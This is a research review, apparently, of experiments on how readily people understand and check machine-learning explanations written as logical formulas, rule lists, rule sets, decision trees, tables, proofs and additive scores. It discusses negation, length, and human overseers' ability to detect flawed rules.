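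| Negated connective | A "not" applies to a whole group | L and not (A or R) | L and not A and not R |

The formulas in the first three rows all express the driving rule. Those in the last row describe the case where the left lane is clear but the car stays where it is.

Each property could help a person as well as a computer. In a decomposable formula, a reader can evaluate each part of an "and" separately because no feature appears in two parts. In a deterministic formula, at most one alternative in an "or" is true at a time, so a reader who finds it can ignore the others. A reader can work through a decisive formula like a decision tree, checking one feature at a time.

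Participants read the formulas as indented, bulleted lists in English. The lists used phrases such as "all of", "one or more of", "not both of" and "none of" for the connectives, and put single negations where English speakers would, as in "a vehicle is not to my left". Each question showed a situation and an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and participants applied the explanation as a rule to decide whether the agent would take a particular action in that situation, such as speeding up.

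The researchers recruited 25 people at MIT, who rated their own familiarity with logic slightly above the middle of the scale. Each person answered 60 questions in about an hour. The researchers recorded whether each answer was right, how long it took and how confident the person felt.

### No advantage for DNF or CNF

People answered 92.6 per cent of the questions correctly and took 32.5 seconds on average. Their mean confidence was 4.56 out of 5. The next table gives each factor's p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the observed one if the factor made no difference.

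| Factor | Accuracy | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Formula size | 0.946 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| "Or" of "and" groups, as in DNF | 0.594 | 0.739 | 0.472 |
| "And" of "or" groups, as in CNF | 0.836 | 0.695 | 0.424 |
| Deterministic | 0.502 | 0.698 | 0.513 |
| Decomposable | 0.996 | 0.176 | 0.040 |
| Decisive | 0.347 | 0.025 | 0.404 |
| Negated connectives | 0.046 | 0.806 | 0.532 |

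Neither the structure that defines DNF nor the one that defines CNF had a significant effect on any measure. Decomposable formulas made people slightly more confident, and decisive ones made them slower. When participants compared four examples afterwards, most picked the DNF or the CNF as the easiest. But when asked about a formula with four levels of nesting, participants described it as "tedious but easy to follow" or said that it might take longer. Many liked being able to stop as soon as one term of a DNF was true, although the nested formulas sometimes required even less checking.

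The setting mattered far more than the form. Seventeen of the 25 participants named chopsticks the hardest setting, and it had the highest workload ratings. Chopsticks required them to add numbers and keep track of which left hand belonged to whom. Triage involved inequalities, such as whether a pulse was between 40 and 70. An explanation with simple logic can therefore still be hard to use if its individual conditions are hard to check.

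Larger formulas took longer to read and lowered confidence, but had no detectable effect on accuracy. (The published table lists eight degrees of freedom for size, which doesn't fit its p-values. With eight, the effect on confidence would be marginal, with a p-value of about 0.046, but the effect on time would still be very strong.) Size, unlike Boolean complexity, varies between equivalent versions of a rule. The analysis treated size as a separate factor, so it in effect compared forms at equal length. A designer who switches forms will often change the length too, and therefore the reading time.

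Negated connectives were the only aspect of form linked to accuracy. Booth and colleagues had expected "not both of" to cause trouble and "none of" to be harmless, since English has the word "nor" but no word for "not both". But 23 participants said that "none of" was particularly hard, and only one mentioned "not both of". So many people complained about "none of" that the researchers stopped listing it when they asked which connectives were difficult, yet participants still named it. One reason they gave was that they had to "flip the logic". The analysis of accuracy combined both kinds of negation, so it can't confirm that "none of" was harder.

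### How much the results can support

The experiment tested six properties of form on three measures, which makes 18 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 18 tests would produce 0.9 false positives on average if form had no effect. Booth and colleagues found three significant results. If the tests were independent, three or more would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time, but the tests used the same answers, so that figure is only a rough guide. A standard correction for 18 tests would lower the threshold to 0.0028, and none of the three results would meet it, since their smallest p-value is 0.025.

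Therefore, none of the three is convincing by itself. The result for negated connectives deserves the most weight because it has other support. Nearly all the participants complained about these connectives, and Chase and Clark found in 1972 that people take longer to judge even a single statement when it contains a "not".

The absence of an effect for DNF and CNF is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a non-significant result doesn't show that two forms are equally readable, especially with 25 participants. They each answered 60 questions, and only about 110 of the 1,500 answers were wrong, spread across eight versions and three settings. With accuracy this close to its ceiling, comparing error rates had little chance of separating good forms from mediocre ones. Response times are less affected by this ceiling, but their standard deviation was 27.8 seconds, so a difference of a few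 seconds would have been easy to miss.

The researchers had also excluded the two bulkiest forms on the list before the experiment, because people in pilot tests were unwilling to engage with them. One of these forms spells out every case in full, which turns the driving rule into "(L and A and R) or (L and A and not R) or (L and not A and R)", with nine literals instead of three. The experiment gives designers some reason to stop routinely converting short explanations into DNF, but it doesn't show that every form is usable at every length.

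### The faulty agents

Booth and colleagues included faulty agents so that participants had to follow the logic of the explanation instead of guessing from common sense. If every agent had driven sensibly, a participant could have looked at the road, decided what a good driver would do, and answered correctly without reading the explanation. The faulty agents appeared in only four of the eight versions, which probably accounts for 12 of the 60 questions.

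Participants did not have to say which agents were faulty. Suppose the explanation was that the car merges when there is a vehicle to its left and its exit is not next, and the picture showed that situation. A participant who answered "yes, it will merge" scored a point, while one who answered "no" because merging seemed wrong did not. The scoring therefore rewarded people for setting aside their own judgement of the car's behaviour, which an overseer needs to use.

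The 92.6 per cent measures how well people follow rules, including dangerous ones. The study could also have tested whether people notice flaws by adding a question after each explanation, such as "Would you let this agent drive?" Its materials were well suited to this, because the good and faulty agents would have supplied both sound and flawed rules, and most adults know that a car shouldn't merge into an occupied lane.

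People were also noticeably less confident when they were wrong, so an overseer's doubts about an explanation may be a useful warning that they have misread it.

### Length, new concepts and repeated conditions

The Harvard and Google experiments all used rule sets, so they can't show whether another form would be better. They do show which kinds of complexity slow readers down. In Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, participants only did verification, checking whether a recommendation for an alien followed from the rules. Lage and colleagues repeated the work in 2019 with some changes to the design, and added simulation and counterfactual questions. Both studies varied three things:

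- **Length.** Rule sets had between 2 and 10 lines, and each rule recommended either 2 or 5 kinds of food or medicine.
- **New concepts.** Between one and five intermediate concepts stood between the observations and the recommendation. For instance, one line might define an alien as "windy" if it was checking the news or coughing, and later rules would refer to "windy". In the alternative version, the rules had no such name and spelled out "checking the news or coughing" each time.
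- **Repetition.** The conditions that applied to the alien appeared in up to five places, so that readers had more lines to consider.

The table shows the estimated number of seconds that each change added to the time people took to answer correctly. The ranges cover the meal and medicine versions of the experiments.

| Change | 2018, verification only | 2019, all three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
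| One more item in each recommendation | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| Defining concepts separately instead of spelling them out | 11.8 to 15.3 | 7.9 to 13.0 |
| One more repetition | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 |

Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of repetition in 2019. Designers of some methods for building rule sets put a lot of effort into keeping rules from overlapping, and Lage and colleagues suggest that this effort would be better spent on length and new concepts.

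They also rank new concepts above length in how much they slow readers, but the results differ between the two studies. Going from 2 lines to 10 added roughly 26 to 30 seconds in 2018 and only 8 or 9 in 2019. Going from one concept to five added about 18 to 34 seconds in 2018 and 24 in 2019. Length and new concepts therefore added about the same amount of time in 2018, while new concepts added more than twice as much as length in 2019. The change of tasks may explain some of the difference.

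In both studies, defining a concept on its own line slowed people down. The researchers had expected the reverse, since a name should save readers from working through the same conditions repeatedly. A separate definition may slow people down because they have to find and combine two lines instead of reading one long one. The materials also put definitions at a disadvantage, because the names meant nothing in context, each concept appeared only twice in the 2019 rules, and every question required all of the concepts. A familiar term like "high blood pressure", used in a dozen rules, might well save time.

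Accuracy changed little. In the 2018 medicine version, people made more mistakes as the number of lines grew, but fewer as the number of new concepts grew. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of complexity make people slow down and think harder. The 2019 study found neither effect. In pilot work for both studies, people who had to answer quickly were much less accurate and tended to guess as time ran out. An explanation that takes a careful reader 20 extra seconds could therefore lead a hurried overseer to answer wrongly.

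The pilots also included a small test of logical form, in which the researchers varied the number of "and"s and "or"s in the rules. They found no significant difference between the two connectives. Longer rules slowed people down, whichever connective had added the length.

These results describe people who were already good at following rules, because both teams excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. Of the 900 people recruited in 2019, 367 remained in the analysis. Some of the others were probably rushing to get paid, but some may have found the rules too difficult. An organisation may not be able to screen its overseers so strictly.

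### The task closest to oversight

Narayanan and colleagues distinguish between intrinsic tasks, which people can do from the explanation alone, and extrinsic tasks, which also require facts about the world. Their example of an extrinsic task is recognising when a system is about to make a mistake. Oversight is extrinsic in this sense, whereas simulation, verification and counterfactual questions are intrinsic.

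Counterfactual questions come closest to what an overseer does. Lage, Chen and colleagues explain in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), a shorter account of the same experiments, that someone can check a model for unfairness by asking whether it would have made the same prediction for a person of a different race or gender. A safety check on the driving rule works the same way. The overseer takes a case in which the car merges, changes "left lane clear" to "left lane occupied", and sees whether the car still merges. If it does, an overseer who knows that it must not will catch the flaw.

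People also found counterfactual questions the hardest, taking between 9 and 21 seconds longer on them than on simulation questions and getting more of them wrong. Verification questions fell between the two on time, with no loss of accuracy. Lage and colleagues recommend simulation as a quicker substitute for the other tasks in future experiments, because the same kinds of complexity slowed people down on every task. Simulation is a reasonable way to decide which of two rule sets is easier to use, but it would overestimate how well people can check a rule by changing its inputs.

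Even the counterfactual questions did not test the overseer's main contribution, which is recognizing an unacceptable result. Participants had to say whether a change would alter the result, but they had no basis for judging whether, for example, a medicine was wrong for an invented alien's sore throat. Lage and colleagues leave error finding to future work. They point out that participants would need similar knowledge of the subject before an experimenter could ask them whether an action was safe.

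### Later experiments on negation and length

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either set of experiments. The closest later work is on computer code. In *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations*, Baron, Granot and colleagues (2024) gave 205 professional developers short programs that tested a condition and printed either A or B, and asked them which letter would appear. The conditions used unrelated features such as "is pink" and "is circle", so the developers could not rely on intuition.

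Part of the experiment compared equivalent conditions that differed in where the "not" went. The developers took about equally long to read "not (p and q)" and its equivalent, "not p or not q" (p = 0.59). They were slightly slower to read "not (p or q)" than its equivalent, "not p and not q", but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). The second pair corresponds to "none of", so the result is consistent with the complaints of Booth's participants but does not confirm them.

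Double negation caused more difficulty. The slowest condition was "not (not p and not q)", which is equivalent to "p or q". The two conditions with double negations were the only ones that produced more than a handful of mistakes. Yet "not not p or not not q", which has four negations instead of three, was faster to read (p = 0.002), probably because each "not not" visibly cancels out. In separate conditions with three features, the first and second negations each slowed people down, but the third did not. With three, every feature had a "not" in front of it, and this regular pattern seems to have helped. Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson had similarly found, in a study of 220 programmers (*Syntax, Predicates, Idioms*), that some negations make code harder to read and others don't. The number of "not"s in an explanation is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty.

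The fastest condition in the comparison was "p and q", which has no negation. The developers saw it with values that made it false, so the program took its "else" branch. Swapping the program's two outcomes has the same effect as testing "not (p and q)", but Baron and colleagues left the letters in place to avoid revealing this. A designer can make the same swap to remove a negation from an explanation. For example, when the left lane is clear, "stay if there is neither a car ahead nor a car to the right, otherwise merge" becomes "merge if there is a car ahead or to the right, otherwise stay".

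*Is Shortest Always Best?* (Calò, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the shortest version of a formula is the best one to put into words. A program found the shortest equivalent of each formula, and 42 people rated how understandable the original and shortened formulas were in English. Shortening often helped, mainly by removing repetition and double negatives. But the shortest formulas were rated no more understandable than those a simpler program had produced using standard logical rules. When people gave a sentence a low rating, they blamed ambiguity 330 times, complexity 306 times and length only 110 times.

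One of the ambiguous sentences had the form "if p, then p and it is not the case that q". The last part could apply only when p is true, or it could apply always. An overseer who chose the wrong reading would check a rule that the system doesn't follow. People rated the sentences, but the study did not test whether they understood them correctly.

Researchers have not settled on a single measure of simplicity. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018), Lage, Ross and colleagues let people's performance guide the choice of model and saw trends towards different kinds of simplicity on different datasets. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) notes that nobody had yet fully investigated how the number of rules, their length and their overlap affect understanding.

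*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* reports a recent experiment in which 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease with help from a conversational AI that explained its decisions in various formats. The format was linked to how much they trusted the system. As in earlier experiments, it was also linked to how long they took and how hard the work felt, but had no significant effect on whether the diagnosis was right. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference in accuracy.

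## Rule lists, rule sets, trees and tables compared

Booth and colleagues compared different ways of writing one formula. Most rule-based models contain several rules, so their designers must also choose how to arrange them, such as in an ordered list, an unordered set, a tree or a table. The arrangement determines how much people must read to know when a single rule applies. Experiments comparing these arrangements go back to the 1970s, and nearly all tested comprehension.

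### The exception that a rule list hides

A rule in a list applies only if none of the rules above it did. If the printed conditions are C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, then the full condition for rule k is:

Cₖ and not C₁ and not C₂ and … and not Cₖ₋₁

Only the first rule in a rule list shows its complete condition. Each later rule also requires that the rules above it don't apply, and this unstated part can be awkward to work out because negating an "and" group turns it into an "or" group. If the first two rules have two conditions each, writing the third as a DNF can take four terms, and each further two-condition rule can double that number.

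The driving rule shows how this could affect safety. Suppose someone swaps the first two lines of the rule list:

If there is a car ahead, merge left. Else if the left lane is occupied, stay. Else if there is a car to the right, merge left. Else stay.

The list still has a line about the occupied lane, which looks like a safeguard, but that line now applies only when there is no car ahead. When there is a car ahead, the first line applies instead, so the car merges into an occupied lane in two of the eight possible cases.

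In disjunctive normal form (DNF), the faulty list is "A or (L and R)" and the sound one is "(L and A) or (L and R)". In the faulty formula, A ("car ahead") is a term by itself, so a car ahead is enough to trigger a merge, regardless of what is in the left lane.

This example is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have shown people both versions and asked them whether the car was safe. A careful reader could catch the mistake in the list's first line, which doesn't mention the left lane either, but the second line might reassure a less careful reader.

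Error localisation would be hard to score here, because you could repair the list either by swapping the first two lines back or by adding "and the left lane is clear" to the first line.

### Rule sets against rule lists

*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) gives a medical example of a hidden condition. The third rule in a list predicts diabetes for patients who are at least 60 and have a BMI above a certain level. The first two rules cover patients at risk of depression and smokers over 50 with a respiratory illness. The diabetes rule therefore applies only to patients in neither group, although it doesn't mention depression or smoking.

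The three researchers tested a method they had developed for learning rule sets against an existing method for learning rule lists. Their participants were 47 Stanford students on a data-mining course who already knew how "if-then-else" works. Each student saw either a rule set or a rule list learned from the same medical data, and answered ten true-or-false questions and two written ones. For the true-or-false questions, students read a few facts about a patient and judged whether they were enough to be "absolutely sure" of a disease. For the written questions, they described all the characteristics of patients with a particular disease.

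| Measure | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answers correct | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Written descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

Students with the list often forgot the negations that came from earlier rules. Some also described one disease in terms of another, for example writing that a patient without lung cancer was likely to have depression. A reader who forgot the negations in the faulty driving list would think its safeguard worked, so even people who have studied logic could plausibly miss the hidden exception.

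The study does not isolate the effect of order, because the two learning methods produced models with different content. For example, the list had no rules for two rare blood cancers. Length is unlikely to explain the result, though. The set had 12 rules and the list had 11, and the list was probably shorter on the page. Lakkaraju and colleagues report an average of 3.17 conditions per rule for the set and 8.46 for the list, but the list's average counts the conditions of all earlier rules again for each rule. If the list's rules were roughly equal in length, each had only about 1.4 printed conditions, and the students would have done worse with about 16 conditions in a list than with 38 in a set.

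The written questions probably exaggerate the difference that an overseer would experience. A correct description based on a list has to include the negations, which is why it took about four times as many words. Ordering rules does create this extra work, but people have to do all of it only when they describe everything that leads to an outcome. The gap was much smaller on the true-or-false questions, at 15 percentage points.

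The marking may also have favoured the rule set. When a patient matched rules for different diseases, the model used a tie-break, so a patient who met every condition of a lung cancer rule could still get a different diagnosis. When a patient matched no rule, the model used a default. Tie-breaks and defaults together decided between 14 and 22 per cent of cases across the paper's datasets. The marking guidelines that Lakkaraju and colleagues describe cover "and", "or" and "if-then-else", but don't mention ties or defaults.

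*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports another usability study, in which people answered more accurately and faster with a new kind of rule set than with competing rule-based models. The new rule sets were also less complex and used fewer features, so we can't tell from this result how much the lack of order among the rules contributed.

### When unordered rules disagree

The main objection to the claim that rule sets have no order is that tie-breaks can impose one. Yang and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification*, imagine a model that diagnoses flu because a patient has a fever. If a higher-ranked rule links blood in the stool to dysentery, the flu diagnosis also depends on the absence of blood, which the flu rule doesn't mention. Rule lists contain the same kind of hidden negation, but it may be even harder to find here because readers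 don't see the ranking. The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues has this problem, since it ranks rules by how well each one fits the training data.

Removing "else" from the faulty driving list would create a similar conflict. The rules "if there is a car ahead, merge" and "if the left lane is occupied, stay" would both apply in the dangerous case. A display that marked the conflict would show an overseer the problem. If a hidden ranking resolved the conflict instead, the overseer would be worse off than with a list, which shows the order of the rules.

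A designer can avoid conflicts between rules by writing them for only one outcome, such as merging, and defaulting to the other outcome when no rule applies. The resulting rule set is in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Its drawback is that no term explains a decision to stay.

Yang and van Leeuwen propose a different solution, in which each rule gives a probability. The example in Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets*, is about flight delays. One rule gives a 72 per cent chance of delay in winter snow, and another gives 35 per cent for evening departures from large airports. Some flights match both rules. Their model estimates the chance of delay for these flights from all past flights that matched at least one of the two rules:

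P(delay | snow rule or evening rule)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 past flights matched the snow rule, 300 matched the evening rule and none matched both. The estimate is then (72 + 105) / 400, or about 44 per cent. The learning method also penalises overlapping rules whose probabilities differ as much as these do, so overlapping rules in the learned set tend to have similar probabilities.

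With this approach, each rule applies whenever its printed condition is true. The combined estimate of 44 per cent could still mislead an overseer, because it would be far too low if snow caused as many delays in the evening as at other times. In the 2022 version, if every case that matches one rule also matches a broader one, the narrower rule replaces the broader one for those cases, so readers of the broader rule still have to look elsewhere for exceptions. Both papers argue that truly unordered rules are easier to interpret, but neither reports a test with readers.

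### Nested conditionals and jumps

In the 1970s, Sime, Green and Guest studied a similar question about programming languages. A programmer can write a decision with jumps, as in "if there is a car ahead, go to line 40", or nest one "if-then-else" inside another. The researchers compared the two styles using small artificial languages and people who had never programmed. These beginners found it easier to write correct programs with nested conditionals.

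A nested conditional amounts to a decision tree written as text. The conditions that apply to an instruction are those that enclose it, so a reader can find them by working outwards. In a program that uses jumps, the reader has to search for every line that leads to the instruction. A rule list is in between. Each "else" contains everything below it, but designers usually print the rules one under another as though they were separate.

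A designer could make the hidden conditions visible by repeating them. The second line of the faulty driving list would become "else, if there is no car ahead and the left lane is occupied, stay". An overseer would be more likely to ask what happens when there is a car ahead. Repetition makes the rules longer, but Lage and colleagues found that each repeated condition added only a second or two to reading time.

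Tables may also help people who write rules. Halverson (1993), in *An empirical investigation comparing IF-THEN rules and decision tables*, studied 30 undergraduates over eight weeks. After four weeks, they covered cases significantly more consistently when they wrote decision tables. Like the experiments with jumps, the study tested people writing rules, not overseers. More consistent coverage should leave fewer flaws to find, but this doesn't show that tables make the remaining flaws easier to spot.

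### Tables against trees

A decision table has one column for each condition and another for the decision. In a "single-hit" table, every case matches exactly one row, so order doesn't matter and ties can't occur. The faulty driving list could look like this:

| Car ahead | Left lane | Car to the right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | clear | either | merge |
| yes | occupied | either | merge |
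| no | occupied | either | stay |
| no | clear | yes | merge |
| no | clear | no | stay |

The second row shows "occupied" next to "merge". A designer who wanted a shorter table could combine the first two rows into one, with "either" in the left-lane column. The table would still be correct, but an overseer would have to work out that "either" includes "occupied".

Tables did best in an experiment that Huysmans and colleagues reported in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). Fifty-one business students with no experience of any of the formats classified cases, checked whether a model was consistent with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers measured the students' accuracy, response time and confidence.

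Other studies reached different conclusions. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) summarises an experiment by Subramanian and colleagues (1992) in which people applied investment strategies more successfully with a tree than with a table. It also describes a comparison in which structured "if-then-else" text beat both trees and tables for finding the conditions that led to a particular action. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 50 students to compare pairs of models from three tree-learning and three rule-learning algorithms, and the students found the trees easier to understand.

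| Study | Formats | What people did | Best format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huysmans and colleagues | Tables, trees, rules | Classified cases, checked statements, compared models | Tables |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Trees, tables | Applied investment strategies | Trees |
| The comparison with structured text | Text, trees, tables | Found the conditions for an action | Structured text |
| Allahyari and Lavesson | Trees, rules | Judged which model was easier to understand | Trees |

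Some of the conflict comes from what the researchers measured. Allahyari and Lavesson collected students' opinions but did not test whether the students understood the models correctly. The models also came from different algorithms, so some may have been easier to understand because of their content. The study didn't include tables, so its result is compatible with the advantage Huysmans and colleagues found for them.

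The tasks probably explain more. A person applying an investment strategy to one case can follow a single path through a tree and ignore the rest. Checking a general statement or comparing two models may require looking at every part, and a table helps because each condition has its own column. Finding what leads to an action means working backwards from the outcome. Experience could matter too. Business students have probably used many tables and few decision trees, whereas people who work with trees would have less to learn. These explanations are plausible, but the four studies differ in too many ways to show which is right.

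There is better evidence that columns help. *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* describes an online experiment in which 338 people answered questions about 18 rules. The rules used eight features and had at most three conditions each. All four groups saw the same rules. One group saw them as ordinary text, and the other three saw them in a grid with a column for each feature and the values shown as text, as coloured shapes or as both.

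Some questions gave a feature and asked about the prediction, such as which prediction was most common among the rules that matched a person with high calcium. People who read ordinary text took more than 40 seconds on average, and those with a grid took about 19 seconds less. Other questions gave the prediction and asked about a feature, such as which magnesium value was most common among the rules for high risk. People with a grid answered these 7 seconds faster than the ordinary-text group when the values were text and 11 seconds faster when they were shapes. No group's accuracy differed from the ordinary-text group's by more than 3 percentage points.

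The rules came from diabetes data, but participants in a pilot had guessed the answers from what they already knew about the disease, so the researchers replaced features such as age and BMI with the names of minerals. This made the study a better test of how well people read the rules, but it also meant that participants couldn't use medical knowledge to notice an absurd rule.

### The shape of a tree

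Trees also differ from one another. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) gave 69 students, data-mining experts and other IT specialists up to 98 questions about trees that classified animals. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves, the endpoints that contain a tree's decisions.

The number of leaves predicted how hard people thought a tree was better than the depth of the whole tree did, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.57 across 11 trees. Performance on a question depended most on "question depth", the number of levels a person had to go down to answer it. On the simplest task, classifying an animal, greater question depth significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons but had no effect on accuracy. A large tree can therefore be quick to use if the answer is near the top.

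Piltaver and colleagues conclude that designers should put the most important information and the most common cases near the top. These two aims can conflict in a safety check, because the most dangerous case may be rare. A tree that covers a clear road in its first two questions and an occupied lane in its sixth would be convenient for routine use but slow to check for collisions.

Negation made more difference than any feature of the tree's structure. People took longer to check negated statements against a tree, found them harder and made more mistakes. Booth and colleagues had found hints of the same problem in formulas. People also rated a tree drawn as a diagram much easier to understand than the same tree in plain text, by an average of 2.31 on a scale with a maximum of 3, but the researchers did not test whether the diagram improved performance.

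### Proofs as trees or text

Some AI systems draw conclusions by logical deduction and can show the steps as a proof. The proof can be a tree, in which premises lead through intermediate steps to a conclusion, or a text that gives the same steps in order. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, reports four studies with 16, 101, 173 and 108 participants. The researchers expected the best format to depend on a person's experience or ability in logic.

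In the smallest study, university students worked through medical proofs while thinking aloud. They rated short proofs as easier than long ones, whichever format they saw. In the study with 101 people, which used only trees, scores on a standard test of reasoning ability predicted how well people handled logical tasks.

The 173 people in the next study saw proofs about invented things, such as "woals" and "luxis", as both trees and text, in static and interactive versions. The format had no significant effect on their scores, even when the researchers analysed people with high and low reasoning ability separately. But when participants ranked the formats at the end, they tended to prefer trees, especially if they had high reasoning ability. In the study with 108 people, each person saw only trees or only text, and again neither format had a clear advantage.

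These results are weak evidence that trees and text work equally well. The average score in the study with 173 people was 2.36 out of 12, and about 61 per cent of them had never worked with propositional logic. Scores this near the minimum make differences between formats hard to detect, just as scores near the maximum did in Booth's experiment. The evidence that people preferred trees is stronger, but this preference didn't come with better understanding.

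*In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, July 2026) reports further studies that varied the content of explanations and people's background knowledge. In one, 63 computer science students decided which statements followed from a small set of facts. One group saw a counterexample showing why a similar conclusion failed, another saw extra assumptions that would have made that conclusion follow, and a third saw no explanation. Their average scores, 21.5, 20.8 and 21.2 out of 24 respectively, did not differ significantly. The tasks were too easy, and the researchers had wanted 158 participants.

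In another study, 95 people explored proofs in an interactive tree, clicking to open each step. Before one of their two proofs, they watched a video that explained the background to about half the steps. The video had no significant effect on the number of clicks, the time taken or how difficult people found the task.

The researchers then repeated the procedure with seven people who knew some logic, and interviewed them. Participants could pass the comprehension test by following the wording of the questions, without looking at the proof. Some who had watched the video still opened every step because they doubted its content. Borgwardt and colleagues recommend supervised studies, with pilots to check that the tasks are neither too easy nor too hard.

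### Tasks that come close to flaw detection

None of these studies of lists, sets, trees, tables or proofs scored flaw detection, but a few of the tasks came close.

In the study with 173 people, some questions required participants to identify the incorrect parts of a summary of the proof. *In the Hand of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2021) combines these with the other questions in a single score, so there is no separate figure for finding errors. Participants could also find the errors by comparing the summary with the proof, without judging whether the proof itself was sound.

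Borgwardt and colleagues also watched 18 users of a formal knowledge-base editor repair faulty knowledge bases. The researchers told them which conclusion was missing, such as that a certain pizza was spicy, and the users had to change the stored facts so that it followed. Most preferred having an explanation to having none. Ten preferred suggested assumptions and six preferred counterexamples. Because the participants already knew what was wrong, the study tested repair rather than detection.

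Two of the tasks that Piltaver and colleagues used are more informative. In one, people checked whether a tree agreed with a general statement about a type of animal, and 96 per cent of their answers were correct. An overseer could check a tree that controls a car against "the car never merges into an occupied lane" in the same way. The result suggests that people can reliably check a small tree against a safety requirement that someone else supplies.

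The other task was to find an unusual property of a class, such as being a flightless bird. People had to find the exception themselves, and only 73 per cent of their answers were correct. The experts got 89 per cent right and the students 64 per cent, although the two groups had done equally well at checking statements. People knew from the question that there was an exception and which class to look in, so an overseer who isn't expecting an exception would probably miss more.

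Software can do some of the checking. Wets, Vanthienen and colleagues show how to turn rules extracted from data into a complete and consistent decision table, even when the rules contain anomalies. This can help with gaps and contradictions, but the faulty driving list has neither, because it gives exactly one decision in every case. Only someone who knows that a car mustn't merge into an occupied lane can tell that two of those decisions are wrong.

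## Rules compared with additive scores

A reader of a list, tree or table looks for the conditions that settle a case. In an additive score, one condition rarely settles a case alone, because each feature adds or subtracts points and the decision depends on the total. Lenders and doctors have long used such scorecards, and designers of AI explanations often have to choose between a score and a set of rules. Neither form is always simpler, because some decisions are short as a score but very long as a tree, and for others the reverse is true.

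### What each form can express

Suppose a doctor diagnoses an illness when a patient has at least three of five symptoms. If each symptom counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the rule takes one line:

a + b + c + d + e ≥ 3

Rosenberg and colleagues trained a decision tree on a rule of this form, and the tree needed 19 splits. A tree can't keep a running count, so it needs a separate split for every sequence of answers that leaves the diagnosis undecided. That takes one split for the first symptom, two for the second and four for the third. Three answers settle the diagnosis only if they are all "yes" or all "no", so six of the eight branches continue to a fourth symptom. Half of the resulting 12 branches continue to a fifth, which gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 6 = 19. Changing the order of the questions doesn't reduce the number of splits, because the symptoms are interchangeable.

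In disjunctive normal form (DNF), the rule needs an "and" group for each of the ten sets of three symptoms, so the formula has 30 literals. A designer can't leave out any group, because a patient might have exactly those three symptoms. Rosenberg and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing "at least three of" as a connective, which makes the rule as short as the score.

Now suppose a lender approves self-employed applicants (a) if they have business accounts (b), and everyone else if they have payslips (c). A tree for this rule, "if a then b, else c", needs only three splits, one for each feature.

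No weighted sum with a threshold can reproduce this rule. Suppose one could, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ for a, b and c, and approval whenever the total is at least t. Four of the eight possible cases then lead to a contradiction:

| Self-employed | Accounts | Payslips | Decision | Required inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | approve | w₁ + w₂ ≥ t |
| no | no | yes | approve | w₃ ≥ t |
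| yes | no | yes | refuse | w₁ + w₃ < t |
| no | yes | no | refuse | w₂ < t |

Adding the inequalities for the two approvals gives w₁ + w₂ + w₃ ≥ 2t, but adding those for the two refusals gives w₁ + w₂ + w₃ < 2t. These contradict each other, so no such weights exist.

A score has to give each feature the same weight for all applicants, but accounts matter only for the self-employed and payslips only for everyone else. Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction. A plain score can therefore get at most seven of the eight cases right. One that does so, 2c + a + b ≥ 2, wrongly approves self-employed applicants who have payslips but no accounts. An overseer who saw only the score would have no line in which to look for the missing exception.

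Many additive models replace the fixed weight with a curve, so that a feature's contribution can rise and fall. These curves can be splines, polynomials or neural networks, according to *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025). They don't help a model match the lender's rule, because the rule's features are yes-or-no, and a curve over two values is equivalent to a weight. Adding terms for pairs of features solves the problem. The score c + ab − ac ≥ 1 matches the rule in every case, but few people would find it easier to read than the tree.

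An additive model whose curves are made of steps can always be converted into a tree. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains that the tree need be no deeper than the model's number of features, if each split may have several branches. The tree can still be large, though. The one for the five symptoms is only five levels deep but has 19 splits.

### Trees against weights for wine and mushrooms

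Rawshan, Wang and Lim point out in *Rules or Weights?* (2026) that earlier experiments conflicted on whether people follow rules or weights better. In one study they cite, rules helped people predict an AI's output, and in another, weights did. They therefore compared a decision tree with linear weights on two datasets, one on wine quality and the other on whether mushrooms were edible.

For each set, the researchers trained a small neural network and then approximated it twice, once with a tree and once with weights. They recruited 340 people online. Some saw only the tree, some saw only the weights, and a hybrid group saw one or the other at random on each trial. Trees were two or three levels deep, and the weights covered three or six features, but this difference in complexity had no significant effect.

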